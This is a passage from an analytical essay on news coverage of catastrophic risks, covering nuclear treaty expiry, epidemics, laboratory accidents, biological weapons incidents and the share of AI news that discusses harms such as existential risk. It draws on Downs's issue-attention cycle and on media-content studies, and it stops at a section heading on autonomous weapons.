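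In the week ending 6 February, more than 130 outlets cited experts from the Arms Control Association, an American group that had campaigned for a replacement treaty, according to the group's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). The figure shows that interest was wide, but it covers only one organisation's press appearances and does not measure how much outlets published. Several headlines in the group's list *In the News* presented the treaty's expiry as the possible start of an arms race, as did Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026). By the last week of February, reporters were mostly quoting the same experts on Iran, an alleged Chinese nuclear test and Saudi plans to enrich uranium, judging by another of the group's lists, *Media Citations*.

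On 18 February, Bob Nixon's *This Week's Under-reported News Summary* (2026) listed the end of the treaty among the stories that the press had neglected, citing articles in Foreign Policy and the New York Times. The story had led a national news programme two weeks earlier, but the complaint is reasonable if it concerns how long the coverage lasted. The expiry was in the headlines for about a week, far short of the months that Stone and McCombs estimate a subject needs to become a leading public concern.

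There was little to keep the treaty in the news. On 12 February the Russian foreign minister said that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did, so reporters had no sudden build-up to describe. Few American politicians were arguing about the treaty either. ZNetwork's *Bad Beginnings*, an opinion article by a critic of the administration, describes a political class with almost no interest in it, apart from a few Democrats, and quotes President Trump as saying in January, "If it expires, it expires." If journalists decide what to cover by following disputes among officials, this dispute was too small to sustain coverage for long.

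### How well Downs's cycle fits

Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle describes some of this record well. Scientists worried about fallout before the public did, dramatic events then alarmed the public, and the alarm passed while thousands of warheads remained. Italian headlines in 2022 suggest the boredom and competition from other news that Downs described.

Downs placed euphoria early in the cycle, before people learn what a solution would require, but with nuclear weapons it came at the end. In October 1963, after nine years of alarm about fallout, the conservative editor David Lawrence wrote that "euphoria" was the new word of the day, and within months the subject had almost vanished. Americans lost interest because they had seen governments sign a treaty and concluded that the problem was being solved, not because they had learned what disarmament would require and recoiled from it.

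The larger problem for Downs's theory is that nuclear war kept returning to public attention. Downs allowed that an issue in the post-problem stage could occasionally regain the public's interest, and a defender of the theory could count the early 1980s and 2022 as examples. But during the 1980s revival, a million people took to the streets of New York and 100 million watched a television film about nuclear war. If the post-problem stage can include a return on that scale, it is hard to think of any pattern of coverage that would count against the theory.

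Downs explained the decline of an issue mostly by changes in its audience. Nuclear war has returned to the news mainly because of what governments did, such as exploding hydrogen bombs in the open air, sending missiles to Europe, or invading a neighbour and talking about nuclear weapons. Peters and Hogwood had expected wars to be an exception to Downs's account. Coverage has followed government actions much more closely than the size of the arsenals. The arsenals grew during the years of little coverage after 1963, and the world's stockpile then shrank from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to under 13,000 in 2022, when fear of nuclear war returned to the front pages.

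## Pandemics, laboratory accidents and biological weapons in the news

Journalists cover biological risk mostly when people are already ill, while nuclear war returns to the news when governments do something with their weapons. Reporting prompted by illness is useful in an outbreak, but it leaves little room for dangers that have not yet made anyone ill. It also works badly for accidents and attacks, because the people responsible usually have reasons to hide the cause.

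### Three diseases in the New York Times

In 2008 the communication researchers Shih, Wijaya and Brossard applied Downs's issue-attention cycle to New York Times coverage of mad cow disease, West Nile virus and avian flu. They counted the stories in successive periods to see when attention rose and fell. To check whether journalists' framing changed over the cycle, they also coded the stories for six frames: the consequences of the disease, uncertainty about it, action against it, reassurance, conflict and new evidence.

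Coverage rose when doctors identified new cases or governments took action, and each disease had its own pattern of attention. The action and consequences frames were prominent for all three diseases, while the use of other frames varied by disease and stage. According to *Framing public epidemic hazards* (tjshih, 2008), a blog post apparently by the study's first author, earlier research on environmental issues had found a "maintenance" stage in which coverage stays fairly level. The epidemics had no such stage, and a disease soon dropped out of the newspaper when there were no new cases or decisions to report.

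The study covers one newspaper and ended while avian flu was still at an early stage, so only two of the diseases could show a full cycle. *Linking psychometric paradigm of risk and issue attention cycle*, a later analysis of 1,626 articles about avian and swine flu, reports that journalists stressed dread and the potential for catastrophe more while coverage of avian flu was rising than while it was falling. Readers therefore saw the worst case mainly when the subject was new. *Attention cycles and the H1N1 pandemic* (Lee, Paek and colleagues, 2012) compared 630 American and South Korean newspaper articles about the 2009 swine flu pandemic and found different cycles, frames and sources in the two countries. The virus was the same in both, so the course of a disease cannot by itself determine how newspapers cover it.

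Officials also have a large influence. In *News coverage of public health issues*, Shih, Brossard and Wijaya (2013) found that government and scientists were the most prominent sources in New York Times coverage of West Nile virus.

Even illnesses that kill many people can get little coverage. Antibiotic-resistant infections kill about 35,000 Americans a year, more than twice as many as homicide did in 2019. *Evaluating the long-term portrayal of antibiotic resistance in major U.S. newspapers* found only 836 articles about antibiotic resistance in the Los Angeles Times and the New York Times combined over 80 years, or about ten a year. Three American outlets published 5,285 articles about COVID-19 in the first three months of 2020. An outbreak has a first case, a place and a rising count. People with resistant infections die one or two at a time in different hospitals, usually of something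 that began as another illness, and the problem has no starting date.

### Ebola in the United States

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa drew international attention in March 2014 and had killed thousands of people by the autumn. In the United States it became a dominant story only after 30 September, when doctors in Dallas diagnosed the disease in Thomas Eric Duncan, who had flown in from Liberia. Two nurses who had cared for Duncan then fell ill, as did a doctor who had returned to New York from Guinea. Those four were the only cases diagnosed in the country by the end of October. Worldwide, people searched for "Ebola" 76 times as often in October as in March, according to *Assessing Ebola-related web search behaviour*.

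Sell, Boddie and colleagues (2017), in *Media Messages and Perception of Risk for Ebola Virus Infection, United States*, examined nine print and three television news sources from July to November 2014. They found 1,262 stories about Ebola in an American context, or about 315 for each of the four people diagnosed in the country. Only 374 had no American context, although more than 18,000 people in West Africa caught the disease that year. Coverage rose a little when the first patient arrived from Africa for treatment in August and far more after a patient was diagnosed in Dallas. The major television networks broadcast about 1,000 segments on Ebola between 3 October and 5 November, or nearly 30 a day, according to a report that Kelly, Squiers and colleagues (2015) cite in *Perceptions and plans for prevention of Ebola*.

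The swine flu pandemic killed an estimated 12,469 people in the United States, while Ebola killed two. Yet four large American newspapers published more articles that mentioned Ebola (2,113 over sixteen months in 2014 and 2015) than swine flu (1,798 over twenty months in 2009 and 2010). Editors had some reason to give Ebola more coverage. It killed about four in ten of the people known to have caught it in West Africa, while swine flu killed about one in 5,000 of the Americans it infected, so an Ebola outbreak in an American city would have been much worse than the same number of flu cases. But by October 2014, it was fairly clear that hospitals in rich countries could contain Ebola.

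Coverage dropped after the midterm elections on 4 November. Sell and colleagues suggest two reasons: candidates had stopped using Ebola as a campaign issue, and doctors were diagnosing no new cases. Either reason could explain the timing, because the last diagnosis came less than two weeks before the vote.

Of the American stories, 96% contained at least one message that could raise readers' sense of risk, and 55% contained at least one that could lower it. Still, Sell and colleagues do not think the reporting was irresponsible. More stories mentioned that the country could stop an outbreak (20%) than that it could not (7%). Only 1% mentioned the possible use of Ebola as a weapon, even though they appeared in the weeks when Americans were reading most about the virus.

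Towers, Afzal and colleagues (2015), in *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear*, treated the news itself as the source of an infection. They compared the daily number of Ebola videos from Fox News and MSNBC with Google searches and Twitter posts over six weeks. In the simplest version of their model, used for the posts,

dS/dt = −βVS/N,

where S is the number of people who might still respond to a news video, V is the number of videos that day, N is the population and β is the strength of the effect. Each video prompts some people to post or search, and those people then lose interest, so later videos have fewer people left to affect. A slightly longer version allows a delay between seeing a video and searching. Towers and colleagues estimated that one video initially led to about 22,000 searches for "Ebola" and that about 12% of the population was open to making one. Americans made some 26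 million such searches in the six weeks. On those estimates roughly two-thirds of the interested public had been used up by the end of October, and another video would have produced only about a third as many searches as the first.

The model accounted for 65% to 76% of the daily variation, and it fitted much worse when the researchers reversed it so that searches and posts drove the news. But an ordinary regression that ignored boredom explained 72% of the variation in posts, against the model's 75%. A separate test of whether videos predicted the next day's posts was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The study makes it likely that television drove much of the interest, but news producers and the public were also reacting to the same diagnoses. The figure of 22,000 searches per video is therefore probably too high, because it includes searches that word of a new case would have prompted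 anyway.

### Coverage before, during and after COVID-19

Before 2020, pandemics took up very little of the news. Pew Research Center found in 2008 that health made up 3.6% of American news between January 2007 and June 2008. The largest category of health news was specific diseases, at 41.7%. Potential epidemics were in a smaller category that also included contamination, so that category made up at most 1.5% of all news. Smith, Shiffman and colleagues (2021), in *The rise and fall of global health issues*, counted 1,204 news items about coronaviruses in 2019 and 9,107,231 in 2020.

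Specialists kept writing about these threats in the meantime. *Informing Pandemic Preparedness Through a Digital Global Health Security Library* describes a collection of more than 2,200 documents published since 1972, most of them about pandemic-scale threats. Nearly a quarter have "flu" or "influenza" in the title. An editor in 2019 could have found plenty of expert warnings, but few that pointed to a coronavirus.

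At the peak in late March 2020, almost 75% of stories in 87 leading American online outlets mentioned the virus, according to Northeastern University's *Pandemic news coverage is falling, but cases keep rising* (2020). Worldwide, coverage peaked on 22 March at just over half of online news, according to *Global News Coverage Of Covid-19 Continues To Decline*, from the GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world. *Quantifying Online News Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Krawczyk, Chelkowski and colleagues, 2021) found an average of 25.3% of online articles from January to October 2020. These figures differ because they cover different outlets and periods. All of them count passing mentions, so they include articles mainly about other subjects, such as football or house prices.

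The Economist's *The Biggest Story Ever?* (2020) searched the magazine's own archive and that of the New York Times. In 2020 the coronavirus appeared in 47% of the magazine's articles and 46% of the newspaper's. Only the word "war" had reached similar shares, during the two world wars, with 54% in The Economist in 1941 and 39% in the New York Times in 1918. The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 killed far more people than COVID-19 had by the end of 2020, but it never took up a comparable share of either publication.

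Coverage then fell while the virus kept spreading. By September 2020 the United States was recording more than 33,000 new cases a day. Northeastern University compared coverage by state outlets with state case counts and found that in Arizona, Louisiana and Texas local coverage did not rise when local cases did. Coverage followed much the same curve in every state, including a dip in late May when the press turned to the killing of George Floyd. Cases of a disease prompt the first coverage, but how long coverage of this one lasted seems to have depended on the national news agenda.

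Even so, the decline took longer than most. Pew Research Center's *COVID-19 was pervasive in the media's early coverage of the Biden administration* reports that most stories about the new president's first 60 days in 2021 referred to the pandemic. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, television coverage of COVID-19 collapsed within days. The GDELT Project's *Pandemic Mentions Collapse Across The World Since Russian Invasion Of Ukraine* reports that mentions worldwide had settled at about half their pre-war level by early March, and concludes that new stories displace old ones. The project's later post, *Covid Continues To Fade Away On The News*, found no general increase in coverage on four news channels even when infections and hospital admissions were rising again.

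The invasion is strong evidence for a limited carrying capacity, since nothing about the virus changed that week. The limit is not strict, though. Smith and colleagues found that COVID-19 did not consistently push HIV, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease out of the news in 2020. Loss of interest inside newsrooms also played a part. *A topic among others*, a study based on interviews with Finnish journalists, describes how reporters run out of angles and sources on a long-running issue and find it harder to persuade editors to run their stories.

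No comparable count appears to cover 2025 or 2026, so it is uncertain whether coverage has returned to its pre-pandemic level. Outbreaks still seem to prompt stories. SEJ's *Are We Ready for the Next Pandemic?* (2026), a background article for reporters published in August by the Society of Environmental Journalists, began with recent outbreaks of Ebola, Legionella and Cyclospora. Legionella normally spreads through water systems and Cyclospora through contaminated food, so neither is likely to cause a pandemic, but both had made people ill that summer, which gave journalists an occasion to write about preparedness. Public awareness fades in the same way. CIDRAP's *As mpox continues to circulate*, from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that American adults' awareness of mpox has fallen sharply since 2022, although the virus is still spreading.

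### Sverdlovsk and the anthrax letters

In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away the hospital's records. A Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany reported an accident before the end of the year, and in March 1980 the American government publicly asked Moscow for an explanation. Newspapers printed the accusation and the denial, but the dispute remained unresolved for more than a decade.

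Nobody outside the Soviet system could report the false missile alarm of 1983 at all, but Western readers knew that people in Sverdlovsk had died of anthrax. They did not know why, and reporters had no means of finding out. Some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the Soviet explanation, contaminated meat, was plausible. An editor who treated the accident as unproven in 1985 was being careful, though the Soviet government had created the uncertainty. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional Communist Party chief in 1979, acknowledged that the military was responsible. In 1994, 15 years after the deaths and after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Meselson's team showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

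The anthrax letters of 2001 killed only five people and infected 17 others, but they were among the biggest stories of that autumn. Somebody posted the spores to NBC News, the New York Post and two senators, among others, in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The first person to die worked for a tabloid publisher in Florida. Few stories have had so many news values at once: an unknown killer, famous targets, a weapon that could arrive in anyone's post, and journalists covering attacks that were also aimed at them.

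Ho, Brossard and Scheufele, in *The polls-trends*, reviewed six years of American polls on anthrax, SARS, West Nile virus and avian flu, and found that people followed the news most closely when new human cases appeared. The anthrax letters soon stopped, but for years it was unclear who had sent them. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory who had died by suicide in 2008. A scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the attack was also a worrying failure of laboratory security, but the public did not learn this until seven years after the last victim died.

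Journalists did not report other attacks as attacks when they happened. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Health officials at first suspected poor hygiene among kitchen staff, and the true cause became known only the next year. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. The cult had used a harmless vaccine strain, nobody fell ill, and for years nobody outside the cult knew about the attempt.

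An accidental or deliberate release usually looks like a natural outbreak at first, so the press covers the illness while people are sick and learns the cause only after the outbreak is over. The handful of cases here support this explanation, but they can't establish that the press cares less about releases than about natural outbreaks, and the anthrax letters are a clear counterexample.

### The bird flu experiments and mirror life

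H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily from person to person. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used to model human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had obtained a similar result with a hybrid virus. New Scientist reported Fouchier's findings that month, but most of the general press did not.

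In December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out details that might help somebody repeat the work. The board had never before made such a request about an unpublished paper's methods and results, and the experiments became international news. The New York Times ran an editorial headlined "An Engineered Doomsday". The virus was as dangerous as it had been in September, but scientists and officials were now openly disagreeing about censorship as well as safety.

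The dispute also gave reporters a series of new events to cover. Flu researchers announced a pause in such work in January 2012, a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication in February, the advisory board reversed itself in March, and the papers appeared in May and June. After that, the argument continued mostly among specialists, although laboratories still held the viruses and the methods were now in print.

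Mirror life had no such dispute to keep it in the news. The molecules of living things come in one of two mirror-image forms. Proteins, for example, consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all its molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. They thought it would take at least a decade before anyone could build one, and recommended against trying.

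The New York Times and the Guardian both covered the warning about mirror bacteria when it appeared, even though the danger had no victims, no culprit and no existing organism. The warning was new and easy to picture, its signatories included Nobel laureates, and some had themselves been working towards the mirror cells they now opposed. A biological risk can therefore get into the news without anyone having fallen ill, but it is harder to keep it there. Few scientists defended building mirror bacteria, so journalists had little disagreement to report. Conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025 gave journalists some further occasions to cover the subject, but the participants broadly agreed. How far coverage fell between these events is unknown without a count of articles.

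### Engineered pathogens and the origins dispute

During the COVID-19 pandemic, millions of readers learned what a virology laboratory does and what "gain-of-function" research is (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily). This could have made the press more interested in engineered pathogens generally, but most of the interest seems to have gone to the question of whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan.

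As indexing predicts, coverage of that question followed officials and intelligence agencies more than laboratory findings. Many news organisations treated a laboratory origin as a fringe theory in 2020, when President Trump was promoting it. In May 2021, 18 scientists called in Science for a proper investigation, the Wall Street Journal reported on an intelligence document about sick researchers in Wuhan, and President Biden ordered a 90-day review. The theory became respectable within weeks, although little new evidence about the virus itself had appeared. It returned to the headlines in 2023, when the Department of Energy's view became public, and in January 2025, when the CIA said with low confidence that a laboratory origin was more likely.

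The dispute over COVID-19's origins is about a past event, and editors can report its death toll and a possible culprit. Whether laboratories should create dangerous viruses in future is a separate question, because a laboratory could cause the next pandemic even if COVID-19 came from an animal market. Researchers could test how far the press separates the two questions by tracking the number of articles on engineered pathogens that mention neither Wuhan nor COVID-19, excluding those about AI helping people to make biological weapons. Without such a count, it seems most likely that COVID-19 mostly increased coverage of its own origins. The warning about mirror life is a partial exception, and readers may have taken it more seriously because they had just lived through a pandemic.

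### The case for restraint

Some of the silence about biological weapons may be deliberate and justified. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody to cause it. Genetic sequences and laboratory methods are the obvious examples, but general publicity can also be hazardous. In a 1999 memo that journalists found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily they could be made. Al-Qaeda then started a small anthrax programme, which failed. After the salmonella attack in Oregon, public health researchers held back a full scientific account until 1997 for fear of copycats.

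News coverage can also cause needless alarm. The anthrax letters set off thousands of hoaxes and false alarms, which took up time at the laboratories testing real samples. During the Ebola scare, 85% of Americans in one poll thought a person was likely to catch the disease from a patient's cough or sneeze. Towers and colleagues counted 22,200 searches for "Do I have Ebola", though virtually none of the people searching can have had it. Psychologists at McMaster University in Canada compared five infectious diseases that the press often covers, including anthrax, with five that it rarely mentions. Their lead author, Meredith Young, worried that repeated coverage leads people to see a disease as a real threat and distorts how they think about their own health, according to CIDRAP's *Study: Media can distort public's views on infectious diseases*.

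The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman disagreed, arguing that coverage of avian flu had died down too quickly. A disease that has killed a few hundred people may deserve more attention, as an early warning, than its death toll suggests if it could one day kill millions. The value of alarming coverage depends largely on what readers can do about the risk. Fear of Ebola in Ohio protected almost nobody, but concern about a dangerous experiment could still lead to better precautions before anyone is infected.

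The risk of helping an attacker is a good reason to leave out methods, and sometimes to avoid advertising how easy an attack would be, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore laboratory safety. In the H5N1 dispute, the attempt to keep a few technical details out of two journals made the experiments famous. Reporters can also cover accidents without explaining how to grow pathogens, as they did in the summer of 2014. They reported that dozens of workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention might have been exposed to live anthrax, and that a government scientist had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington. Within a few months, both stories had to compete with Ebola for coverage.

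## How the press divides its AI coverage among risks

Nuclear war and epidemics can drop out of the news for years, but AI has stayed in the news since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. An AI risk that gets little attention is therefore probably losing out to other stories about AI. Several groups of researchers have counted those stories, using datasets that all end before September 2026, when coverage of AI takeover surged.

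### AI news and news about harm

Reporters seem to treat AI and climate change as separate subjects, even where they overlap. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets through Media Cloud, an open platform for analysing news. From January 2025 to June 2026, about 10% of stories mentioned AI, about 2% mentioned climate change, and only about 0.05% mentioned both. If the two subjects appeared independently, about 0.2% of stories (10% of 2%) would mention both, four times as many. The 0.05% figure may be too low, because some articles about the electricity that data centres use may never contain the words "climate change".

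AI took up much less of the news in the previous decade. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covered 7.9 million articles that 325 American sources published between 2012 and 2020. AI appeared in 125,567 of them, or 1.6%. Simon used a different set of outlets, so the comparison is rough, but a sixfold difference probably reflects real growth.

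Most AI coverage isn't about danger. Imbrie and colleagues looked for articles that framed AI as an international or commercial race, a threat to jobs, a source of wealth or a source of killer robots. Only 2.6% of the AI articles used any of these frames, and many of the rest reported what companies were doing. Using a much broader definition of risk coverage, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found at least one harm in about 40% of the AI articles from 2022 to 2024 that they analysed. Percentages for particular risks are usually shares of the articles that describe harm, so they are larger than they would be as shares of all AI news.

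### Seven categories of harm

Allaham and colleagues collected links from the GDELT Project's database by searching for 40 keywords, ranging from "ChatGPT" and "driverless car" to "autonomous weapon". The articles dated from January 2022 to October 2024 and came from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. After removing press-release services and other sites that were not news outlets, the researchers had 178,172 links, from which they managed to download 31,252 articles.

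OpenAI's language model GPT-4o picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarised each harm in a sentence. It then sorted the harms into the seven categories of the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT and elsewhere compiled from 56 earlier lists of AI risks. It identified 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. An article counts once in every category it touches, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

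| Category | Catastrophic risks it includes | US articles | All six countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Reckless races to develop AI | 37% | 36% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons | 31% | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | None | 20% | 20% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | AI takeover | 20% | 19% |
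| Misinformation | None | 20% | 19% |
| Privacy and security | None directly | 14% | 15% |
| Human–computer interaction | Gradual loss of human control over decisions | 9% | 9% |

In American outlets, socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 37.3% of the articles, misuse in 31.1%, and system safety and failures in 20.0%. Misuse was the most common category in Britain, India, Australia and Israel.

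The 20.0% doesn't measure how much coverage AI takeover gets, because the system safety category is too broad. It includes AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, but also AI that is unreliable, AI whose decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. An article about a chatbot that makes arithmetic errors counts the same as one about AI seizing power. Mislabeling by GPT-4o is not the cause. When the researchers compared its labels with their own on 300 harms, it scored 0.90 overall and 1.00 on system safety, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

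The misuse category is just as mixed. It covers plagiarised student essays, faked nude photographs, government surveillance, autonomous weapons and biological weapons. Misuse appears in nearly a third of the articles, but we can infer little from this about how much coverage its most dangerous forms get.

The repository also records how many of its source documents mention each category, which provides a rough standard for judging these priorities. Misuse ranked third in the documents and second in the news. Misinformation ranked last of the seven categories in the documents but fifth in the news, narrowly behind system safety. Only the rankings are worth comparing, because a document that classifies AI risks is meant to list them all, while a news article usually covers one or two. Misuse, for example, appears in 71% of the documents, more than twice its share of the articles.

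### Left, right and the missing newspapers

Allaham and colleagues also sorted American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% of those from left-wing outlets. Right-wing outlets also covered discrimination and toxicity more often (36.1% of articles compared with 24.9%), but covered socioeconomic and environmental harms less often (25.7% compared with 36.7%).

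Left-wing and right-wing outlets often meant different things by the same kind of harm. In right-wing outlets, misuse could mean a government making AI "woke" or using it to remove conservative views from the internet. Left-wing outlets worried about AI that spreads far-right propaganda or false claims of voter fraud, and very few of their articles mentioned that it might advise terrorists on biological weapons. On system safety, left-wing outlets tended to write about unreliable chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this last difference but do not count it, so its size is unknown.

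The right-wing group is also small, with about 460 articles, roughly three-quarters of them from Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller. These sites publish a lot of commentary, so some of the difference may come from comparing opinion with reporting. Outlets just right of centre, such as Forbes and Fortune, mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harms more than any other group did (40.2%).

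The researchers lost more than 80% of the articles they had identified to paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links. They collected 836 articles on AI harms from Forbes and only 366 from the New York Times. Some of the national samples come mostly from one publication. The Jerusalem Post supplied 190 of the 266 Israeli articles, and the Daily Maverick 148 of the 206 South African ones. All the articles were in English, which particularly limits what the Indian and South African figures can show. The study also pools nearly three years of news, from before and after the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show whether attention to any risk was rising.

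*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers an earlier period and three newspapers that such samples tend to omit because of paywalls: the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Trained coders read 208 articles about AI that these papers published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Concerns about power and regulation appeared in 27%, bias and inequality in 25%, and crime, war or security in about 10%. Five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" was almost absent, and writers who used it tended to dismiss the idea as unrealistic.

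Vicsek and colleagues conclude that these newspapers were cautious, meaning that their journalists distrusted grand claims about AI. Such caution makes coverage of AI takeover less likely, because a reporter who finds current systems clunky has little reason to warn that later ones might seize power. That judgement was defensible in 2021, but it depended on what AI could do then and needed revising as AI improved.

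The tone of an article also varied with the people it quoted. Company sources appeared in 155 of the 208 articles. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Activists appeared in just eight articles, seven of them mainly negative. Subject matter probably explains some of this, since a report on a new product naturally quotes its makers and a report on a wrongful arrest does not. Still, few of the people reporters talked to about AI had a professional reason to bring up its worst risks.

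### Extinction and loss of control

A larger study by the same group comes closer to measuring coverage of AI takeover. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 articles describing AI harms, from 27 countries and the same months as the six-country study. Their initial classification, based on government and company policies, had no category for existential risk, so they added one after finding such warnings in a sample of the harms. It covers human extinction, loss of control over AI and AI whose goals conflict with human interests. The category is slightly wider than AI takeover because it also includes fears that AI could set off a nuclear war.

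Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the articles. Societal risks, mainly economic harm and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI and harm to mental health, appeared in 14.2%. Content safety risks, which include sexual deepfakes and instructions for making weapons, appeared in 8.3%, and environmental risks in 1.9%. Existential risks appeared in almost four times as many articles as environmental risks, which fits Simon's finding that stories rarely mention AI and climate change together.

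The 7.24% is probably somewhat too high. In a test on 1,060 harms that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o found 95% of the existential ones, but a quarter of the harms it called existential belonged elsewhere. If it made errors at the same rate in the full set, the true share would be about

7.24% × 0.75 / 0.95 ≈ 5.7%.

The test sample contained only 38 existential harms, so this correction is rough. The model also did badly on several other categories, including malfunctions, and the researchers left those out of their results, so the study can't show how existential risk compares with ordinary AI failures.

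The six-country study allows a rough comparison. Existential risks appeared in 6.7% of the North American articles in one study, and system safety appeared in 20.0% of the American articles in the other. Both samples came from the same database with nearly the same keywords, so extinction and loss of control probably account for no more than about a third of the articles in the system safety category.

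The 7.24% for existential risk corresponds to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all 42,853 AI articles the researchers downloaded. If that proportion had held in 2025 and early 2026, when AI appeared in about a tenth of all news stories, existential risk from AI would have appeared in roughly 0.3% of them.

Allaham and colleagues describe existential risk as a small but not entirely insignificant part of AI coverage, and see little evidence that the press had adopted a doomsday view of AI. Their figures support this. The figures also suggest that journalists did not ignore the subject, since on average one in 14 articles about AI's harms mentioned existential risk. But that count includes passing mentions and mockery as well as serious warnings.

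Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles and left-wing outlets in 6.8%. This agrees with the examples from the American outlets, but the two studies share many of the same articles, so they aren't independent evidence. Europe and the Middle East had the highest regional figure, at 9.0%, and Africa had the lowest. Right-wing outlets in Oceania stood out, with 23.1% of articles mentioning existential risk and 61.5% mentioning societal risks. Those percentages would fit three and eight articles out of 13, and the researchers note that such outlets barely feature in the Oceania sample.

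### Changes over time

Neither of Allaham's studies tracks a risk from year to year, but Imbrie and colleagues did this for an earlier period. They counted an article under the "killer robots" frame if it mentioned AI along with terms such as "killer robots", "autonomous weapons", "laws of war", "existential risk" or "threat to humanity". The count therefore combines autonomous weapons with AI takeover. It also includes articles with the word "ban" near a mention of AI, so it could include reports about banning facial recognition.

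The killer robots frame appeared 480 times in nine years. The competition frame, which presents AI as a race between states or companies, appeared 1,702 times, the world without work frame 688 times, and the economic gold rush frame 670 times. Killer robots peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, when the frame was almost as common as competition and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was especially active. By 2020 its share had fallen to 0.2%, the lowest of the four, while competition was at 1.3%.

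The killer robots frame still appeared 96 times in 2020, well above its nine-year average of 53. Its share of AI coverage fell because reporters were writing much more about other AI topics.

Press releases also inflated the lead of the competition frame. Three services that distribute company announcements (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) accounted for about 30% of its appearances and 45% of the gold rush frame's, but only 7.5% of the killer robots frame's. In the New York Times, the killer robots frame appeared 121 times and the competition frame 105 times, so journalists there were evidently willing to write about frightening uses of AI. Articles with the killer robots frame mentioned Elon Musk more often than anyone else, which suggests that a famous name helps a story get coverage.

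For more recent years, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tracks harmful events involving AI through the news. Its February 2026 report, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts these events into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes have taken up a growing share of the coverage, some a declining share, and others have come and gone. A risk can therefore receive a smaller share of coverage even while reports of AI incidents are increasing overall.

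Reports of AI incidents have increased quickly. In the AI Incident Database, a collection of media reports, they rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the total for 2024 (Booth, 2026). But AI news of every kind was growing too. In a conference presentation in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents had remained a stable share of all the AI events it detected, while the website of the OECD's own *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes that share as falling. On either account, the growing number of incidents is not a sign that the press has become more preoccupied with AI's harms.

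These counts are less useful for measuring how much attention a risk gets. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the system groups articles about the same happening into a single event. A story reported worldwide can therefore add as little to the total as one reported by a single local paper. In November 2026 the monitor included one entry for an AI system that deleted a law professor's lecture notes and one for a fraudster who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a £154 million company bid. AI takeover has not happened, so it can enter the monitor only as a hazard, which is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. A month of debate about it might add very few entries.

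## Autonomous weapons in the news

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has publicised the dangers of autonomous weapons internationally since 2013, long before most newspaper readers had heard of other dangers from AI. It has a memorable name and the backing of a Nobel laureate, and it regularly offers photo opportunities. News organisations have covered the subject in bursts, mostly around events scheduled by campaigners or diplomats.

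### The launch and the open letter

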